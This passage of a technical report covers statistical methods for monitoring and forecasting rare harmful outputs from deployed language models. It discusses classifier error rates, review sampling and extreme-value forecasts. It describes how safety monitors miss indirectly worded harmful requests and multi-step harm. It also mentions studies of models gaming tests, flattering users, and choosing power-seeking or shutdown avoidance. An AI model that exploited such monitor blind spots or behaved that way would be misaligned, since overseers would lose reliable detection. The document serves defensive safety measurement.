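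The lowest false-alarm rate in this table for ordinary short prompts is 0.2%, which would still produce 20,000 false flags in 10 million prompts. Harmless questions about computer security are much harder to classify correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the chosen probe each flagged 6.7%.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work, each containing one request, action or explanation. On 6,282 test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces and raised at least one false alarm in 5.44% of the harmless conversations. A language model supplied the labels, and the researchers left out pieces where its answers were inconclusive, so real traffic is probably harder to classify.

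The false-alarm rate depended strongly on the traffic. At the same settings, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. At a stricter setting, it flagged three sessions (0.09%). Three language models used as classifiers flagged none, but Alfano and colleagues point out that zero flags in 3,217 sessions is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%. At 0.12%, 10 million harmless sessions would produce 12,000 false alarms.

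Other kinds of misbehaviour are harder to recognise than cyberattacks. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 22 language models judge 3,010 answers, paired so that each task had one good and one bad answer. The bad answers included insecure code, agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and tricks that satisfied a test without doing the work. The best models missed fewer than 10% of the bad answers, and the worst missed about 70%. Models that missed fewer bad answers tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

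Training helped only with the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model to spot insecure code, its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of the coding answers that gamed a test. A fleet's harm scores may therefore be no use for detecting a new kind of harm.

A more basic problem is that a harmful output occurs only when the model complies, and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor tested had its lowest recall on the harmful requests that a model would answer. Both the model and the monitors react to blunt wording, so an indirect request tends to get past both. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, looked acceptable on the whole benchmark but let through 19 in 20 of the harmful requests that the model would answer. At 5% recall, the harm rate in the opening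 example would have to rise about 600-fold to stand out in the count, compared with 34-fold at 90% recall.

Harm can also build up over many steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. Scoring each step separately can miss this kind of harm.

Recall in live use is unknown because nobody has a list of the harmful outputs that the monitors missed. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

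### A second classifier for the flagged outputs

Operators can reduce false alarms by passing flagged outputs to a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose the second classifier keeps 90% of the harmful outputs that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones. About 8 harmful and 100 harmless outputs then remain from the original 10 million, few enough for a person to read in a day. The count of remaining outputs has a standard deviation of about 10, so harm would have to rise fivefold to stand out, rather than 34-fold.

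Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system of this kind, built mainly to stop requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. At that rate, it would still wrongly refuse 5,000 of 10 million harmless queries, so the 0.1% in the opening example is realistic.

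*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents: activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

The fivefold figure depends on the two classifiers making unrelated mistakes. Anthropic found that its probe and its larger classifier caught different things, but *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that the monitors it tested all missed the same kind of indirect request, so combining them did not help. The results may differ because Anthropic was studying deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards. Either way, a second classifier run only on outputs the first one flagged can remove false alarms but cannot recover anything the first one missed.

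### Counts that add exactly

An *exceedance count* is the exact number of values above a fixed threshold, and a server merges these counts by adding them. Four counters, for scores above 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, take 32 bytes. The instance must also record how many outputs it scored, so the server can turn counts into rates.

An exceedance count is the number of scores above a fixed threshold. This is closer to what an operator wants to know than a percentile, which gives the score at a fixed fraction of the data. The count needs no interpolation between stored quantiles, and any summary with a bucket edge at the threshold already contains it. Its chance variation is also easy to estimate, because the standard deviation of a count of rare, independent events is about the square root of the count.

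If an operator replaces the classifier, the old and new counts should not be added together. Running both classifiers on the same outputs for a few days shows how their counts compare.

Counts are most useful before merging. Suppose the 10 million outputs come from 1,000 equally busy instances, and one of them develops the fault from the previous section, which makes 1% of its outputs harmful. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 new harmful outputs. Those 90 flags are less than one standard deviation of the fleet's total of 10,009. But the faulty instance normally has about 10 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so its new count of 100 is easy to notice.

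Small faults get lost among the false alarms. If 5 of an instance's 10,000 outputs are harmful, its expected number of flags rises from 10 to 14.5. An alarm set at 22 flags would catch this fault about 2% of the time and would raise about 0.7 false alarms a day across the fleet. With a perfect classifier, a quantile near the maximum caught the same fault every time.

Flags may also arrive in clusters, because people retry a prompt when the answer disappoints them. If every harmless prompt that triggers a flag arrived four times, the standard deviation of the fleet's count would double to 200, and the harm rate would have to rise 68-fold to stand out. An operator should estimate the variation from past counts and treat the square root as a minimum. Counting each user at most once a day would remove much of the clustering, but the server would need to recognise users across instances.

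### Lists of the highest scores

Each instance can keep a list of its k highest-scoring outputs with their text, because a count does not show what the flagged outputs contained. When a new output scores higher than the lowest entry on the list, it replaces that entry. To merge two lists, the server pools them and keeps the k highest-scoring outputs.

The merge is exact. If k is 1,000, an output in the fleet's top 1,000 has fewer than 1,000 outputs ranked above it, so it must also be in its own instance's top 1,000. The order of merging doesn't matter as long as the programs break ties by a fixed rule. If a judge gives only five different scores, thousands of outputs may share the top score. Assigning each output a random number when it arrives can break these ties fairly.

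Text takes up far more space than scores. At 4 kilobytes per output, a list of 1,000 outputs takes 4 megabytes, and 1,000 instances would send 4 gigabytes in total. The instances can send only the scores at first. The server then merges the lists and fetches text only for the outputs on the merged list, an average of one per instance.

How many harmful outputs a reviewer finds depends on how well the classifier ranks the outputs it flags. If harmful outputs score no higher than the other flagged ones, the top 1,000 of the example's 10,009 flags will contain about one of the nine harmful outputs. If only 100 harmless outputs score higher than the lowest of the nine, all nine will be in the top 109. The recall and false-alarm rate at a single threshold are the same in both cases.

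One person who sends the same prompt a thousand times could fill the list of highest-scoring outputs. Keeping only the highest-scoring output from each user prevents this, and the lists still merge exactly. The list also creates a privacy risk that numerical summaries avoid, because it consists of the conversations people would least like others to read. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI argues that showing people only the interactions that look problematic limits wider human review.

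If reviewers confirm seven harmful outputs on the list, the fleet produced at least seven. The list gives no upper limit, because it never includes the harmful outputs to which the classifier gave low scores. (An operator can also extrapolate from the highest scores to scores that have not yet occurred, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Reviewing outputs at random

To set an upper limit, people have to read outputs that the classifier did not choose. Suppose they read n random outputs and find no harm. At a harm rate of h, the probability of this result is (1 − h)^n. Setting it to 5% and solving for h gives

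h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher harm rate would have produced at least one harmful output more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit.

| Random outputs read, none harmful | Upper limit on the harm rate | Upper limit on harmful outputs per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
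| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A limit of one in a million therefore takes 3 million reviews. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. If one harmful output turns up among the 3 million, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million. By the same rule, a developer needs to test a classifier on 3 million harmless outputs, with no flags, to show that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million.

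A language model could screen the 3 million outputs and pass only the suspicious ones to people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000. But if they found no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate would then be 3/(r · n), where r is the model's recall. That is 1.1 in a million if r is 90%, and 20 in a million if r is 5%, as it was for Llama Guard 3 on the requests that mattered.

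### Sampling by score band

According to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a defect rate, but the estimate varies widely when defects are rare. Sampling only the defective outputs would be ideal, but reviewers can't identify them in advance, so harm scores can serve as an imperfect guide to which outputs to sample.

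The operator can divide the outputs into score bands and review a random sample from each. If band j contains N_j outputs, and reviewers read n_j of them and find x_j harmful, the estimated number of harmful outputs is

Σ N_j · x_j / n_j

Suppose reviewers have time for 10,000 outputs and the classifier's threshold is 0.5. The flagged outputs number roughly 10,000.

| Score | Outputs | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
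|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Below 0.5 | 9,990,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 9 harmful outputs, or 0.9 in a million, when the true number is 10. Without the weights, 7 harmful outputs in 10,000 reviews would suggest a rate of 700 in a million.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same estimator to measure how often a model's answers are correct. It explains that the scores need not be accurate because they are only used to divide the outputs into groups. Random sampling within each group and the weights make the estimate valid, and badly calibrated scores still help if the groups have different error rates. The paper also separates what the labels prove from what random sampling makes likely. In this example, the labels alone prove only that between 7 and 9,990,007 outputs were harmful,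 because nobody has read the other 9,990,000.

Random sampling narrows this range, but less than the estimate of 9 might suggest. By the 3/n rule, finding nothing in 6,000 low-scoring outputs is consistent with up to about 5,000 harmful ones in that band. If reviewers had drawn the one harmful output that was in the band, the estimator would have counted it as 1,665. The estimator is right on average because occasional large overestimates offset its usual slight underestimates.

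For 10,000 reviews of randomly chosen outputs, the standard error would be about 100 harmful outputs. Sampling by band reduces it to about 41, nearly all of it from the lowest band. The best allocation for estimating the harm rate would put about 93% of the reviews into that band and lower the standard error to about 34, but reviewers would then expect to find only one or two harmful outputs instead of seven. An operator who wants to find and stop harm should favour the highest-scoring outputs, although this makes the estimate of the harm rate slightly less precise.

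The band sizes and the samples both merge exactly. The band sizes are differences between exceedance counts. To draw the samples, each instance can give every output a random number and keep the outputs with the highest numbers in each band. The server then merges these samples the same way it merges the lists of highest scores.

### Correcting the flagged rate

An operator who knows the classifier's error rates can try to correct for them without sampling. If q is the fraction of outputs that the classifier flags, then q = h · r + (1 − h) · f, and so

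h = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the opening example q is 0.10009%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, so the formula gives the correct harm rate of one in a million. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f can change the estimate greatly. If the developer had measured f as 0.099%, the estimate would be about 12 in a million, and if they had measured it as 0.101%, the estimate would be negative. A developer would need more than a billion outputs known to be harmless to measure f so precisely that an error of one standard error would shift the estimate by no more than one in a million.

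The correction works well for common behaviour. At a harm rate of 2%, the same error of 0.001 percentage points in f would change the estimate by about that much, which hardly matters.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more careful method, which combines a small set of human labels with a larger set from a machine judge. The method can also group outputs by the judge's confidence and model the judge's errors separately in each group. This helps if the judge makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low.

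It seems less useful to ask a judge how hard each case is. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the models rated almost everything as easy, and one put all 250 items in the two lowest difficulty levels. The correlation between these ratings and actual errors was only 0.18 to 0.31.

The same study tested its corrections on labelled items chosen in proportion to the true classes. According to the study, this made the corrections look better with few labels than they would with a simple random sample. An operator can't choose items this way because the review is meant to find out the true classes.

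### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine human and machine labels to decide when a deployed model has become worse. At each step they estimate the error rate with a formula like the one Deng and colleagues used for toxicity:

η · (machine labels, many outputs) + (human labels, few outputs) − η · (machine labels, the same few outputs)

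Each bracket is an average, and η is the weight given to the machine labels. The result is unbiased no matter how inaccurate those labels are, as long as the program chooses η using only earlier data.

The program averages these estimates over all steps so far and calculates a lower confidence limit for the average. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper limit for the pre-deployment error rate by more than a set tolerance. The confidence limits hold at all steps at once, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the program runs. In the main experiments this level was 25%.

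In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, using 1 human label and 15 machine labels at each step. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. More accurate machine labels shortened the delay. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and η adjusted over time, the alarm came at about step 450.

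The method saves 30 to 80 human labels, but it is slow to detect a fault that begins late. Suppose a model works normally for 10,000 steps and its error rate then rises by 5 percentage points. The average since the start takes another 2,500 steps to rise by 1 point.

The experiments did not cover rare harm, which is a much worse case. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the best η, which depends on how closely the machine labels follow the human ones. If machine labels are plentiful, the formula gives the following results for the example classifier.

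| Harm rate | Best η | Reduction in variance compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 81% |
| One in a million | 0.0009 | 0.08% |

If one output in a million is harmful, the method would work best with almost no weight on the machine labels. Among 10,000 outputs with both kinds of label, there would be about ten false alarms and almost certainly no harmful output, so the correction would be noise. Giving the machine labels full weight would make the estimate's standard deviation about 30 times as large as using the human labels alone. With one human label per step, it would take a million steps on average to label the first harmful output. Human reviewers are therefore more useful when they concentrate on chosen score bands.

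### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. These estimates are among the few public figures for rare events in a chatbot's live traffic.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
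| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people and messages appear in more than one row.

Users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.01% is 250,000 messages a day, or 1.75 million a week. With 700 million weekly users, 0.07% is 490,000 people, so each sent about 3.6 such messages a week on average. These messages evidently arrive in clusters, so their daily number will vary by more than its square root.

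These are signs in conversations, and the rate of harmful outputs also depends on how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in recent traffic by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, but did not say how common they remained. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model's responses were unsatisfactory 8% of the time. Multiplying 8% by 0.01% gives 8 bad responses in a million messages. That is probably too high for this category, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

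OpenAI used such tests partly because the real conversations are so rare. It said that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improve. In a footnote, it compared the problem to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000. At that rate, the classifier from the opening example would be wrong about 11 of every 12 messages it flagged.

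People sometimes disagree on the right answer too. When psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. An estimate based on one reviewer per response could change noticeably with a different reviewer.

OpenAI also warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. If it then reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.02% of messages, emergencies may have doubled, or the classifier may be wrongly flagging one more message in every 10,000.

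## Forecasting harmful outputs that have not yet been seen

Counts, lists and reviews describe outputs that already exist. A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 queries without finding a harmful answer may want to know how many harmful answers the next 100,000 queries will produce. The 3/n rule gives only an upper limit of about 300. To forecast the number, the developer needs to know more about each test than that the answer was harmless, and also needs an assumption about the shape of the tail.

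### How to extend a tail

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, for many distributions, the maximum of n independent values follows one of three known shapes after a change of scale, once n is large. Tails that fall off roughly exponentially, such as those of the exponential, normal and log-normal distributions, lead to the *Gumbel* shape. Power-law tails, such as that of the Pareto distribution, lead to the Fréchet shape, and many distributions with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull shape.

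In the earlier example of exponentially distributed output lengths, the logarithm of the fraction of outputs longer than x falls in a straight line as x increases. Someone who had measured only the 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles, 921 and 1,382 tokens, could extend the line and correctly estimate the 0.9999 quantile as 1,842 tokens. For most other distributions with a Gumbel limit, the line is only roughly straight, and only far out in the tail.

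### A probability for each query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applies this idea to language models. The paper starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability p that a randomly sampled response to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. If a model answers the same query 1,000 times and three of the answers contain such instructions, p is about 0.3%.

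A harm score describes one output, while a query's elicitation probability, p, depends on every response the model might have given. A query with a p of 1% usually gets a refusal with a harm score near zero, so one response is unlikely to reveal the risk. Conversely, an output with a score of 0.99 may come from a query that almost never produces such a response.

Elicitation probabilities can therefore separate queries that all drew refusals, which gives a developer a tail to extend before any harm has occurred. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

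score = −log(−log p)

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0 when p is 37%, and 2.3 when p is 90%. Every score corresponds to a probability below 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Let S(x) be the fraction of queries with a score above x. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, then

S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

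For large x, ε is small and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β = ax + b

with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The tail is also roughly straight for other distributions whose maxima approach the Gumbel shape. Now let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Since S(Q) = 1/n,

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Q is the forecast for the worst of n queries. Suppose the score is −1.5 at 100 queries and −1.0 at 1,000. Solving the two equations gives a = −4.61 and b = −11.51, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score.

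| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 55% |

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with −b instead of +b, which contradicts their previous line. The printed version would give a score of 5 at 100,000 queries, which corresponds to a probability of 99%.

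They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. With 1,000 queries, they treat the highest score as the level that 1/1,000 of queries reach, the second highest as the level that 2/1,000 reach, and the tenth as the level that 1/100 reach. They expect a Gumbel shape because a language model's average error falls as a power of the computation spent on training it, and picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, with n as the effort. This analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

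The same line gives two other forecasts. The *behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. In the example, a probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, which about one query in 540,000 would exceed. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries draws the behaviour when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

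As in the earlier example of a million queries a day, this can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and checked those forecasts against larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the queries in each small set.

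The table gives the average error in powers of ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so the forecasts of worst-query risk were often poor in absolute terms. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

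The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the worst-query risk less often than the log-normal fit, 34% of the time compared with 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 and the log-normal fit's by only 0.08, probably because the ten highest scores out of 1,000 lie further into the tail than the ten highest out of 100.

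These results are narrow because, in most of the tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. Multiplying token probabilities gives this value quickly, but the value excludes outputs that give the same information in other words.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and checked whether they contained a keyword. Forecasts of the worst query had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The error was 0.47, or a factor of about 3, when they assumed that the worst query seen so far would remain the worst. The test went only as far as 10,000 queries, and a response can contain a keyword without giving useful help.

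The researchers also tested forecasts for ordinary use, with about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the log-normal fit did about as well, so the advantage of modelling the tail separately depends on what the developer measures.

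### Importance sampling

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repetition is expensive. The earlier test in which Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each took 3.13 million responses. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered model that produces harm more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated p = (1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · P(x_i) / U(x_i)

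Here x_1 to x_k are responses from the altered, unsafe model, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. P and U are the probabilities of a response under the original and unsafe models, respectively.

Suppose p is one in 10,000 and the unsafe model makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely. Among 500 of its responses, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000. The estimate of p is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

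Angell and colleagues create the unsafe model by *activation steering*. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusal and weaken it. Strong steering produces more harmful outputs, but they may be ones the original model would hardly ever produce. They therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe model write only the opening of the response. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the queries.

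The method matched estimates from repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. Repeated sampling on this scale cannot check much lower probabilities, because even at one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary responses contains only one harmful response on average. It could not confirm published estimates as low as 5 in a trillion.

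Angell and colleagues suggest that better estimates of p could also improve the Gumbel-tail forecast. Their own method for predicting new queries does not extrapolate beyond the largest p in the test set. It estimates the probability that at least one of n new queries has a p above τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the fraction of test queries with a p of at most τ. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the estimate is zero, however large n is. The predictions were accurate when Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded queries into test and deployment sets, but rewordings of the same question could fall into both sets, which made the task easier.

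### Three other estimators from 2026

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method starts many responses at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how they are developing. It gives each group about the same number of continuations and adjusts the continuations' statistical weights to compensate.

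Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look like refusals and two have begun to comply. The program continues 50 copies from each group. The copies from the second group share its weight of 2%, so each counts as 0.04%. If five of them end in harm and no others do, the estimated probability is 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but good groups make it vary less.

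In one test, a classifier rated about one in 80,000 of a tiny model's stories as toxic. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its average estimate over 40 runs differed from the reference value by 1%, compared with 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But estimates from individual runs varied by more than the probability being estimated, so 40 runs are too few to show which method is more accurate.

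There is better evidence that the method's samples can also remain usable when the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the existing samples, the steered model's estimates were 58% too low, while the best versions of their method stayed within about 2%. The search had tuned the steered model to the old definition, so it rarely produced stories that were toxic only under the new one. Reusable samples would help a developer whose safety rules change often.

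*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also uses importance sampling, but trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The method needs no examples of the event, only a signal that guides training towards it. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command.

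The tests covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in the text. Estimates for these events could be checked even when the events were very rare, because the model computes the token's probability at every step, even when it chooses another. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting training.

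A harmful answer is harder to recognise than a single token and can take many more forms. Yang and colleagues warn that if training makes some of the ways the event can happen more likely and neglects others, the samples may look consistent while missing much of the risk. The estimate would still be right on average over enough runs, but most single runs would underestimate the risk.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the effect of more attempts per query instead of more queries. They assume that attack success rates across queries follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If attacks have succeeded on a fraction A of the queries after n attempts each, the forecast for N attempts is

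1 − (1 − A) · (n/N)^α

where α describes how many queries have success rates near zero. If A is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

In tests by Feng and colleagues, forecasts from 100 to 1,000 attempts had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking from single attempts can be misleading. The formula's predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it must eventually be too high if the model never answers some queries harmfully.

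| Method | Access needed | Accuracy depends on | Rarest event checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered unsafe model | Model weights | The unsafe model failing in the same ways as the original | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Weighted Ensemble | Control over generation, ideally also activations | Unfinished responses showing how they will end | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights and a guiding signal | The signal covering every route to the event | 1 in a billion |
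| Beta fit | Responses and verdicts only | Success rates following a beta distribution | Forecasts of up to 1,000 attempts per query |

The choice of estimator also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on single-token events in small models. Their own method usually did better when both errors were equally bad, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Some methods often returned exactly zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

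### What a fleet must record

In live use each query normally gets one response, so an operator cannot measure elicitation probabilities directly from live traffic. The operator could instead take a random sample of recent queries and have a separate copy of the model answer each one many times. A thousand responses to each of 1,000 queries is a million responses, or 0.04% of 2.5 billion messages a day. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation further by stopping early on queries whose elicitation probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest.

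Several machines could share this work. Each would keep an 88-byte record of the number of queries it had tested and its ten highest elicitation scores. The server would merge these records without error, as it does the lists of the highest harm scores. A ReqSketch with a 1% limit on relative rank error would also work, but a KLL sketch of a long stream might discard most of the top ten.

Interpolated values are not an adequate substitute, because the interpolation rule would then determine the slope. Suppose the ten highest of 1,000 scores lie exactly on the line in the worked example, but a program stores only the first and the tenth and spaces the other eight evenly between them. The fitted line then gives 45% instead of 37% for the worst of 100,000 queries. Logit interpolation would place all ten almost exactly on a straight line even if the real tail were curved, so the fit would look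 excellent either way.

The judge's errors also affect the tail. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a query with a true p of one in a million appears to have a p of about one in 1,000. Importance sampling would not correct this, because it estimates how often the judge flags responses, whether or not they are harmful.

### Where the forecast can fail

Even if the tail is perfectly straight and the developer makes the best possible use of the ten highest of 1,000 scores, the estimated slope has a standard error of about a third of its value. Forecasting for 100,000 queries means extending the line to a score 1,000 times rarer than the tenth-highest, so the forecast score of 0 has a standard error of about 0.5. One standard error either way corresponds to probabilities from 19% to 55%. The simple line fit that Jones and colleagues use is less efficient, so its range would be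 wider.

Even with the correct line, the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries depends on which queries are drawn, and would fall between 27% and 64% in 95% of cases. Repeating the evaluation on fresh queries reduces the uncertainty in the line but not this variation. In the tests on dangerous substances, averaging forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error in behaviour frequency.

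The tests also extrapolated the tail by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion is a factor of 2.5 million, and no experiment has checked whether the line stays straight that far, though Jones and colleagues think forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation than the tests did.

A change in users can invalidate the forecast even at the tested scale, because the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study of this problem, examines rare failures mainly because a shift in inputs can make them much more common.

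Small changes in wording may be enough to make a harmful response much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. In a direct check with 100 responses per query, at least one response was harmful for 11% of queries in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewording.

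Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as queries change. The updates might need to be frequent. In the worked example, about one query in 540,000 has an elicitation probability above 50%. If 0.1% of 2.5 billion daily messages were the kind of query in that example, the fleet would receive 540,000 of them in about five hours. Attackers could also adapt between updates, or share a successful prompt so that thousands of people send it at once.

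A new kind of failure may not show up in the earlier tail. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual combination of words that makes the model comply 90% of the time, while all other queries follow the line in the worked example. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of these. The ten highest scores would then look normal, and the line would predict an elicitation probability of 90% or more for only one query in 3.2 billion, when the true frequency is more than 30,000 times as high.

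This does not contradict extreme value theory, which describes what happens far enough into the tail. The developer cannot tell from the 1,000 scores that the tail changes further out. They would need to test about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones. A fault introduced after the test, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025, could not appear in the earlier scores.

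Developers can also search for failures directly, by optimising prompts or by training the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in deployment, or miss those outside the area it explores. The search could still find the unusual combination of words, but the developer would then have to estimate separately how often users send it.
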